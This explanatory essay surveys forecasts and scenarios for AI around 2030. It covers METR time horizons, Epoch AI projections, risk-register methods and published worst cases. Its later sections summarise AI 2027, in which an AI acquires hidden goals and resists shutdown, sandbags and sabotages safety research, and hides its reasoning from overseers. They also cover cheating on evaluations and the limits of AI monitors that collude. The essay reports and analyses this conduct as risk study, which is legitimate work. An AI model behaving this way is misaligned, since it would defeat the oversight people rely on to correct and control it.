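# Best-case and worst-case scenarios for AI around 2030

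## Forecasts, projections and scenarios, and the state of AI in late 2026

Forecasters, government offices, AI companies and commentators have published many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) might change the world by about 2030. Some describe cured diseases and booming economies, others mass unemployment or AI systems that nobody can control. Best-case and worst-case scenarios describe the most and least desirable outcomes that an author considers plausible by a given date, meaning consistent with present knowledge and worth preparing for. Some of these accounts are at least partly predictions and others are not, though readers often take them for predictions. It therefore helps to distinguish forecasts, projections and scenarios, terms that writers on AI tend to mix up.

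A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with a probability or a range. A projection is a trend carried forward on stated assumptions, and whoever makes it need not believe they will hold. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, usually one of a set.

Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, compared more than 400 full and partial definitions of the term and found a good deal of agreement, although scholars had complained for decades that there was none. They combined these into a definition of a scenario as a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it, which belongs to a systematically prepared set of meaningful alternatives. By that standard, a single story about 2030 is not quite a scenario, though many writers call it one. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) meets the standard,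 with five contrasting futures. It does not estimate how likely any of them is.

Forecasts, projections and scenarios also fail in different ways. A forecaster is unreliable if outcomes repeatedly fall outside the stated range. A projection only shows what would follow if a trend continued, so an unexpected outcome doesn't make it wrong, but it can fairly be criticized for poor assumptions. A scenario that never comes true may still have been useful if it led someone to find a weak point in a plan.

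### How long a task can AI complete?

Many arguments about 2030 rely on a single measurement, METR's time horizon for AI agents. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An agent is an AI model with tools and a controlling program that lets it act, look at the result and act again, so it can plan and carry out a job with little human help.

METR sets its agents self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, mostly with success criteria that a program can check. It also pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Each agent gets six runs at every task. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, on which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

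p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%, and β sets how steeply that rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is shorter, at t = h / 4^(1/β), so with β equal to 1, an agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours; the agent itself usually finishes several times faster. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its success rate on individual tasks varies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times are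 for someone like a new hire or a freelancer who does not know the project, and the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

The Government Office for Science cites a rise in the 50% horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The second figure, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is uncertain, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of the 228 in its suite took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success, but METR did not endorse any of these estimates.

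*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents the latest measurement, METR's results on a suite with far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main figures from the news site The Information. It reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

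The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the early growth may have been easier to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The British government's figures start at 4 minutes, within this easier range, so they probably overstate the pace of progress.

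### One quantity, told three ways

If the 50% time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every seven months, METR's older estimate of the trend, it would double seven times in the 49 months to December 2030 and reach 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time human work. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it would double more than thirteen times over the same period and reach about 500,000 hours, or some 250 working years.

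The hundredfold gap comes entirely from the choice of which years to extrapolate, and both rates fit some stretch of the data. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR had noticed a possible speed-up in its first report, but based on only six data points.

A forecaster has to estimate how likely different outcomes are, not just extend a trend line. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast of the horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. Suspecting that growth had sped up, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, meaning that the true figure was judged as likely to be above 24 as below it. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours (a one-in-five chance of less) and the 80th about 40 hours (a one-in-five chance of more). By March Cotra thought this forecast much too conservative, and the work-week figure from November is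 indeed at about its 80th percentile. To illustrate with made-up numbers, a forecast for 2030 in the same style might give a median of three working years, a 10th percentile of two months and a 90th percentile of three centuries. A range that wide is not unreasonable, given how far apart the two trend lines end.

A scenario might describe a tax authority that, in 2030, asks an AI agent to replace its ageing payment system, a job that would take the authority's programmers two years. The agent finishes in five weeks. Nobody on the staff understands the new code well enough to check it, so the authority keeps using the agent to maintain it. When a fault appears in the spring, officials can only ask the agent what went wrong. In a companion scenario, the authority has the same agent, but its auditors insist that a person sign off every change, and the project takes eighteen months.

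The two stories have the same time horizon but differ in adoption, which is how widely people use AI, for what, and with how much autonomy. Capability, by contrast, is what an AI system can do when someone tries to use it for a task. A trend line for task length doesn't show differences in adoption, and showing them is a large part of what scenarios are for.

### Why 2030

The choice of 2030 is no doubt partly a preference for round numbers. But the inputs to AI are also physical and slow enough to build that one can reason about them four or five years ahead, and at current growth rates AI could change enormously in that time. The Government Office for Science describes outcomes by 2030 rather than particular models because any description of those models would soon be out of date.

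The fullest projection of AI to 2030 is *AI in 2030*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, and Google, which is spending heavily on larger models, has an interest in the conclusion that larger models will continue to justify their cost. Epoch AI states that the views are its authors' own, and the report lays out its argument clearly enough for readers to check each step.

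The argument has four steps. First, computing power, or compute, mainly drives AI progress, because the most useful new algorithms are those that let developers use more of it. Second, compute can keep growing on its present path as long as investment does. Third, performance on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, tends to improve predictably with scale once it has begun to improve at all. Fourth, better performance is worth money, so investment continues. The argument is somewhat circular because the second step depends on the fourth. If AI stopped making money, the compute trend would fail too.

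The compute used to train the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth continues to 2030, the largest models will be trained with about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025, on clusters of chips costing about $200 billion. Epoch AI expects there to be enough electricity for this. It also expects human-written text to run short, but not to stop the trend, because models can train on images, video and data generated by other models. The revenue of leading AI companies had been tripling each year, and at that rate would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030.

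Two figures in the report help explain why the projection stops where it does. The world's stock of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. This can continue for a while because a single run used only about 2.5% of the stock in 2025. But if that share roughly doubles every year, one run would need every such chip in existence about five to seven years later. Training compute therefore cannot keep growing at this rate much beyond 2030 unless chip production speeds up.

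According to Epoch AI, the most likely causes of an earlier break in the trend are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research, which would speed progress up. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method cannot predict when human-level AI will arrive. Extrapolation works only for benchmarks that already show progress, and nobody knows how much of human work those cover. The 2025 report used proving a substantive new theorem without help as its example of a task on which scaling had not yet brought much improvement, but AI systems have since done this. Epoch AI offers its projection as a minimum, and that is the best way to read it.

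### AGI, superintelligence and take-off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Epoch AI's definition requires AI to do any cognitive task as well as a skilled human. In the middle path of the British scenarios, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a considerably lower standard. People who give different dates for AGI may therefore expect the same future but define the term differently. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

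Some authors expect to get from one to the other quickly through take-off, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and progress accelerates sharply because each better system helps to build the next. Until recently this was mostly theoretical. In November 2026, METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that capabilities at the company had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. It judged that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

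A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Research on algorithms needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute held fixed, speeding up research two to three times then takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

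In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the report as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating into a take-off. More capable AI provides more research labour, but a shortage of compute for experiments may limit what that labour can achieve. A doubling without any such shortage rules out the strictest version of this objection, but not a shortage that emerges later, which Davidson always thought more plausible.

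### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has attracted money and users on a scale that few technologies have matched. The Government Office for Science reports that the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic grew several-fold a year, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in autumn 2026. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

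Capability is harder to sum up because it depends so much on the kind of work. On tasks with a checkable answer, the exponential trend continues. METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly because developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but difficult where success is vague or takes months to show. Results were similar at Epoch AI, where Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the organisation's work and found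 that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the time-horizon charts by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how AI performs in their own research. Extending METR's results to the best models of September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

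The gap is startling, but some of it may come from how the comparison was made. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general capability index, since METR had not measured those models directly. Anthropic, which has released no comparable data, may be well ahead of both companies. Some real requests are also impossible as posed, and a modest share of those would keep any worker's success rate below 80%, however short the task. Even so, these corrections would have to be very large to turn 12 minutes into a day. METR's earlier work is also consistent with Naam's. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

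## What makes an outcome a best case or a worst case

Better measurements of AI's abilities would narrow the disagreement over how fast it is improving, but they would not settle whether faster improvement is good. An investor may call rapid progress the best case for 2030 and someone who fears losing control of AI may call it the worst, but both are judging the outcome by the speed of progress instead of by how good the results are.

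The best and worst cases for AI are the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider. The speed of AI progress matters only if a forecaster explains why fast progress would lead somewhere good or bad. A best or worst case can also be the most likely outcome. For example, someone convinced that companies will soon build superintelligence and fail to control it thinks the worst case is the most likely one.

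The British Government Office for Science scores each of its scenarios for 2030 from 1 to 5 on capability, security and job losses separately, which makes them useful for testing these distinctions. The security score covers both whether AI stays under control and how much harm malicious users do with it.

### Is a stall good or bad?

In the Slow Burn scenario, AI progress slows after 2028. In 2030, capability and job losses each score 1 out of 5, and security scores 4. Teachers and nurses mostly keep their jobs. Junior staff in fields such as accountancy and customer service fare worse, and many who lose their jobs take new ones at much lower pay. AI helps discover drugs but makes no breakthroughs on its own, and it adds little to economic growth. A market correction wipes out many start-ups.

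A teacher might call this the best case, but a patient whose disease faster research would have cured might call it the worst. In the office's fastest scenario, decades of scientific breakthroughs happen within a few years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient stands for everyone now alive, because ageing and disease will eventually kill them all. The analysis is person-affecting, which means it counts only what happens to people who already exist.

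A simple calculation shows why this view favours taking risks. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence that went well would raise this to 400. If it has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, their life expectancy after launch is 400 × (1 − *p*) years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 90%. Bostrom's simplest model assumes even longer lives and puts the limit as high as 97%.

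The model behind Bostrom's 97% figure counts only expected years of life, and he does not conclude that such a risk would be acceptable. His later models allow for progress in safety and for the possibility that extra years matter less to someone who already has many. Accepting a high risk is still often the best choice in these models, and for many settings the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

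The simple calculation compares launching with never launching, whereas a stall only delays the launch. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes the launch. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if a superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would still be good for existing people, counting only lives, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A pause devoted to safety research might achieve that, but Slow Burn might not, because cuts in investment also hold back safety research and a sudden breakthrough could later catch institutions unprepared.

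The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom set aside the impersonal view, which aims to minimise the risk to humanity's survival, but acknowledged that one would have to consider it, among other things, to say which timeline is best overall. In an online discussion of the paper, critics objected that a count of life-years leaves out how people now alive also care about their children and the survival of the world. Bostrom agreed that the person-affecting stance is not the right one all things considered, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view.

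Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears being killed by AI before the age of 65, so the disagreement is not only about whether to favor the living or future generations. Two people who count only existing lives can disagree because one thinks catastrophe is much more likely, or expects waiting to reduce the risk much more. For existing people, a stall is good if the danger is large and shrinks quickly with time, but bad if the danger is small or nobody uses the time.

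### Booms with a catch

Take-Off has the fastest progress of the British scenarios. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and the economy grows substantially. But the AI systems are misaligned. During training they acquired hidden goals, including gaining influence and resisting control, and by 2030 they have significant control over critical systems.

Judged only by income and health in 2030, this future might rank above all the others, because most of the harm comes later. A ranking of outcomes for 2030 therefore has to include the prospects that people face in that year. Someone cured of cancer in 2029 has gained something real, but shares with everyone else a danger that an arms race between the United States and China has made worse.

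Whether an outcome is a best case can also depend on who gets the gains. In Transformation Economy, another of the scenarios, AI is generally safe, medicine improves greatly and productivity soars, but many office workers lose their jobs and most of the profits go abroad. As a made-up example, if a country's output rose from 100 to 130 while payments to foreign owners rose from 0 to 40, its residents would have 90 to share, 10 less than before, even though the world as a whole would be 30 richer. A British finance minister and a shareholder in California could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether this is a best case. Two people in Britain could disagree as well, if one received a new medical treatment and the other lost a job as a paralegal.

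Practically everyone would consider human extinction by 2030 the worst outcome. Moral views differ mainly on how much would be lost. On a person-affecting view, the loss is limited to people who already exist, while on an impersonal view it also includes everyone who would have lived later. The practical dispute is over whether extinction within four years is plausible. Authors who leave it out of their worst case usually do so because they think it too unlikely, rather than because they find it tolerable, so the choice of a worst case depends partly on how unlikely an outcome can be and still be included.

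### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

Professional futurists distinguish possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces these categories to Henchey (1978). Later authors drew them as a cone that widens from the present, with the most likely futures near the centre.

In Voros's version, a possible future might happen, even if it would take knowledge that nobody yet has, such as how to build a warp drive. A plausible future could happen given our present understanding of how the world works. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends point that way. Each of these groups contains the next. A preferable future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen, whether current trends point to it or most people consider it absurd.

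Authors pick their best and worst cases from the futures they consider plausible. If an author loosens the standard for what counts as plausible, both cases become more extreme. Two authors with the same values and expectations can therefore publish very different worst cases just because one has a stricter standard.

That boundary also moves with time. Voros's example is the first Moon landing, which once seemed preposterous, was later planned, and then happened. AI has moved the boundary faster. For instance, it proved new theorems soon after Epoch AI's 2025 projection. The Government Office for Science kept its extremes well within what is possible. Even its lowest capability score means AI far more capable than that of 2026, and its highest security score still allows for some malicious use.

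### The reasonable worst case

Emergency planners have to decide which scenarios are too unlikely to count as a worst case. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of that risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes.

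Officials then estimate how likely the reasonable worst case is over the next five years, or over two years for malicious threats such as cyberattacks, which change faster. This chance is not always remote. For a pandemic caused by an unknown disease, they assume that up to half the population falls ill and put the chance at between 5% and 25%.

The method paper for the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, explains that every risk needs the same kind of scenario because officials might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another. Writers on AI can make the same mistake when they compare a future of rapid progress in which everything goes right with a cautious one in which everything goes wrong.

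According to the method paper, officials also generally left out events with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks, it was enough to have credible evidence that someone had the intent and ability to carry them out and that the country was vulnerable.

Even with such a generous limit, officials made one of their worst cases far too mild. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), the 2019 assessment allowed for 820,000 deaths from pandemic influenza, but only 200 from any other emerging infectious disease. Covid-19, which belonged to the second category, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the planners' figure.

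The death toll in the influenza scenario was large enough, but officials assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic and that they could not stop it from spreading. They planned to deal with the illness and deaths, and gave too little thought to testing, tracing and isolation. A worst case can therefore be severe enough but describe the wrong kind of disaster. Similarly, a government that had prepared only for mass unemployment caused by AI would not be ready for AI systems that escaped human control.

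The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also shared a concern, raised in a 2010 review of the swine flu response, that people mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The Inquiry favoured using several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case.

The British government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and assesses it by a separate method. Asked whether the next risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the current one already referred to AI as a chronic risk. That category suits a slow loss of jobs or trust better than a sudden loss of control, which would call for an emergency response. But officials also have to show how chronic risks could worsen sudden events, such as by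 AI speeding up cyberattacks.

### Shackle's potential surprise

A limit of 1 in 100,000 is useful only if someone can estimate the odds. The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought nobody could estimate them for some decisions, and from the late 1930s he developed a measure of plausibility that doesn't use probability. Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, explains the theory and argues that it could give scenario planning the foundation it lacks.

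Shackle's objection starts with decisions that change the circumstances in which people make them, so that nobody will ever face the same choice again. He called these crucial decisions. Anyone can toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads, but an oil company that dismantles refineries because it expects a shortage cannot repeat that decision a hundred times to see how often it turns out well.

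Probabilities must also add up to one. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance to an AI stall by 2030, 50% to steady progress and 20% to take-off, and then thinks of a war that destroys most of the world's chip factories. To give the war any probability, the planner has to lower at least one of the other figures, even if nothing has made those outcomes seem less possible.

Shackle therefore asked people how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. The scale runs from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for something that seems impossible. The ratings do not have to add up to a fixed total, so the planner can give the war a moderate rating and leave the other three at zero.

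Defenders of probability can reply that a planner should reserve some probability for "something else". Shackle answered that this only admits the list of outcomes is incomplete, and that the planner must still revise the figures when a new possibility emerges. His answer is only partly convincing. A planner who has reserved 10% for the unforeseen can take the probability of a new possibility, such as a war, from that reserve and leave the other figures unchanged. But nobody knows how large the reserve should be, and for a technology as new as advanced AI it might have to be very large.

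Shackle also proposed an account of how people pick a best and a worst case. For each option, they focus on the gain and the loss that most hold their attention. An outcome draws more attention the larger it is, and less if it would be more surprising. If *y*(*x*) is the surprise attached to a loss of size *x*, and φ measures how much attention the loss draws, then the "focus loss" is the *x* for which φ(*x*, *y*(*x*)) is highest. The "focus gain" is defined the same way for gains. People then choose between options by comparing these pairs, according to their appetite for uncertainty.

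Suppose a government is thinking of handing its benefits system to AI agents. The table uses invented numbers and one simple rule for φ, which multiplies the size of the loss by (1 − surprise/10).

| Possible loss | Size | Surprise (0 to 10) | How arresting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project runs late | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Months of wrong payments | 60 | 3 | 42 |
| The whole system collapses | 200 | 9 | 20 |

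The focus loss is months of wrong payments. Other outcomes would be less surprising, and others would be more damaging. It is close to what the British planners mean by a reasonable worst case, except that it has no probability attached.

The method handles extinction poorly. If extinction has a size of a million, the simple rule gives it a score of 1,000 even at a surprise of 9.99, far higher than anything else in the table. It drops out only for someone who thinks it impossible. So two people who both consider extinction by 2030 extremely unlikely may focus on different worst cases if one thinks it barely credible and the other thinks it impossible. A different rule for φ could limit the weight of enormous losses, but the theory does not determine which rule is right.

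Another drawback of potential surprise is that two outcomes may both seem perfectly possible even though one is ten times as likely as the other. A government with a limited budget needs to know which is more likely, so the scale is better suited to choosing which scenarios to include than to deciding how much to spend preparing for each.

### When students imagined the worst

Whichever measure people use, they have to be able to imagine an extreme. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this with 37 psychology students in the last semester of an honours thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked them to predict as accurately as they could when they would submit. The interviewer also asked when they would submit if the thesis went as smoothly as possible, and when they would submit if it went as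 badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates.

| Prediction | Average days from the call | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Realistic | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average. That figure understates how long they took, because the averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

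More than half of the students finished later than their own worst-case dates. Nearly all of them should have finished by then if those dates had reflected the worst that could happen. Only about 38% finished between their best-case and worst-case dates. As a group, the students described worst cases that were close to typical outcomes.

Thinking about the worst made the students less optimistic as a group, but it didn't give them a better idea of what would delay their own theses. On average, the worst-case dates were only 6.9 days too early, a gap small enough to be due to chance, whereas the realistic dates were 21.6 days too early. But the typical error for an individual student was about 23 days for both kinds of date, because some worst-case dates were much too late while others were still much too early.

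A later experiment in the same paper suggests why. Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish a school project. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 1% were about problems they had had in the past. The students were imagining a story of how the project would go, and each step they added made that story less probable, however sensible it sounded.

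This was a small study of students at one university, all of whom were predicting their own work. Predicting someone else's work gave a different result in the last of the paper's five experiments. Students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Other students, asked to predict when they would finish, expected 8.5 days, a slightly larger error in the opposite direction. These observers thought more about possible obstacles and about how long the person had taken in the past.

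A best-case forecast of AI capability might turn out to be too slow, even though the students' best-case predictions for finishing their theses were too fast. The students were predicting their own work, while most people who write about AI in 2030 are observers. Leaders of AI companies are more like the students when they predict their own next product, so we might expect them to be late. Progress in AI as a whole, though, comes from thousands of competing teams, and one team's success can make up for another's delay. Cotra's forecast of AI time horizons for 2026, for instance, turned out to be too cautious.

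The thesis study gives more reason to doubt the width of a stated range than to shift it in a particular direction. The planners who allowed for 200 deaths were not predicting their own work, and their worst case was still much too mild.

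## The worst cases described for the years around 2030

Published worst cases for AI differ mainly in what goes wrong. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and lists the main ways it could have happened. He uses 2030 loosely and would accept 2035 or 2040.

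Barak groups the failures into five kinds, which can overlap. People might use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI systems might escape human control and disempower or kill people. A few people might use AI to take power in a democracy, or grow so rich from AI that they dominate politics. Authoritarian countries might overtake democratic ones. Finally, many smaller failures might add up to a disaster with no single cause. Barak calls this a "hot mess" and thinks it is the most likely explanation if things go badly. Another worst case, which unsettled stock markets in February 2026, describes an economic collapse, which Barak does not list as a separate kind of failure.

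Most of these worst cases involve many steps. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a one-in-three chance of happening. The outcome itself may be more likely than that, because other routes could lead to it. It helps to know which step the rest of a scenario depends on most.

### Loss of control in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of losing control of AI, a month-by-month story in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. It draws on trends in computing power and benchmarks, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to predict the future as accurately as they could, so the story is partly a forecast, although their median dates for AGI were later than 2027.

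The story begins with the unreliable AI agents of 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on models that speed up AI research, hoping to pull ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the company's new model, Agent-2, and both governments begin to treat AI as an arms race. A month later, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs as well as the best human, but faster and more cheaply. The company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because a shortage of compute for experiments limits how much the extra programmers help.

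The speed-up in AI research reaches tenfold in June and fiftyfold in September, when OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, then adjusting for the speed-up from AI. At fifty times the normal speed, eight years of research takes about two months. This speed already allows for a severe shortage of compute. The 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, which makes them equivalent to some 15 million researchers, but progress is only 50 times as fast. If the shortage were worse than assumed, research that takes months in the scenario would take years, and people would have more time to notice problems.

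OpenBrain trains its models mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and only a little to be honest. Where the company cannot check the answers, training rewards claims that merely look honest. Agent-4 therefore ends up with goals that helped it score well, such as continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. People cannot discover this by reading its reasoning, because models from Agent-3 onwards no longer think in written English. They pass themselves long lists of numbers, which may carry over 1,000 times as much information as written words. Agent-4 sabotages the safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4.

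The rest of the story depends on this change from an AI that cuts corners to one that works against its makers. The change happens in both endings, so neither shows what would follow without it. Researchers disagree about what goals such systems would have, as the scenario acknowledges. According to the scenario, if AI systems still think in mostly faithful English when they automate AI research, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the outlook will be better.

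### The two endings

OpenBrain finds evidence against Agent-4. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, almost as if they had been putting effort into doing it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal workings suggest that its reasoning often involves deception and takeover, but such probes also raise false alarms. The safety team can show that its methods would miss a hostile AI, but it can't show that Agent-4 is hostile. With China only two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

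In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose only aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. AI 2027 holds that this part of the story would work even if Agent-5 were no more persuasive than a typical corporate lobbyist. In 2028 the company releases Agent-5 to the public, while the United States and China build robot factories and weapons under AI direction. In 2029 the two countries' AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that puts a jointly designed successor in charge. The successor serves the AI systems instead of either country. In mid-2030 it kills humanity with biological weapons to make room for more factories and solar panels.

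In this story, most diseases have cures and nobody is poor by late 2029. The worst harm comes after these gains, as in the British Take-Off scenario. The story is therefore hard to refute by pointing to good news, which it predicts until a few months before the end.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story, and the company shuts the model down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which thinks in English and speeds up research only twentyfold, compared with Agent-4's seventyfold by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see how, so they can test which training methods work. Meanwhile, the US president merges the leading American projects, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The company has an apparently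 aligned superintelligence by April 2028.

Even in this ending, by the time the superintelligence arrives, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that supposedly show it is aligned, and the staff know they could not tell if those were wrong. *AI 2027* says in its notes that this ending was harder to produce because it had to reach a good outcome from the same starting point. It describes the ending's technical assumptions as optimistic and does not recommend the ending as a plan.

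In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), AI Futures Project questions whether OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down, as it does in the organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. The new scenario also gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind, which looked more realistic at the start of 2026. With several close rivals, a company would have more to lose by pausing, and each AI system would face competition from others.

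### Would a failing AI act as an adversary?

Barak finds *AI 2027* more realistic than the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that story, an AI called Sable escapes, then releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it computing power. *AI 2027* relies less on a sudden leap in ability, but Barak thinks recent experience has made it less likely too. When current models cheat, they usually follow the letter of their instructions or ignore common sense to finish a task. They do not generally pretend to do one task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. Barak calls this pattern "bounded misalignment".

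He also doubts that current models are too weak to scheme. An OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with reasoning so long that even the summary ran to 125 pages, and a system that can do that can also carry out a long plan.

If Barak is right, companies can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor misses a dangerous action 30% of the time and the monitors' mistakes are independent, the chance that ten monitors all miss it is 0.3 to the tenth power, about 6 in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all the monitors are colluding with the system they watch, the chance of missing the action is at least 5%, however many monitors the company adds. Copies of one model probably share blind spots even when they don't collude, so the monitors also need to differ.

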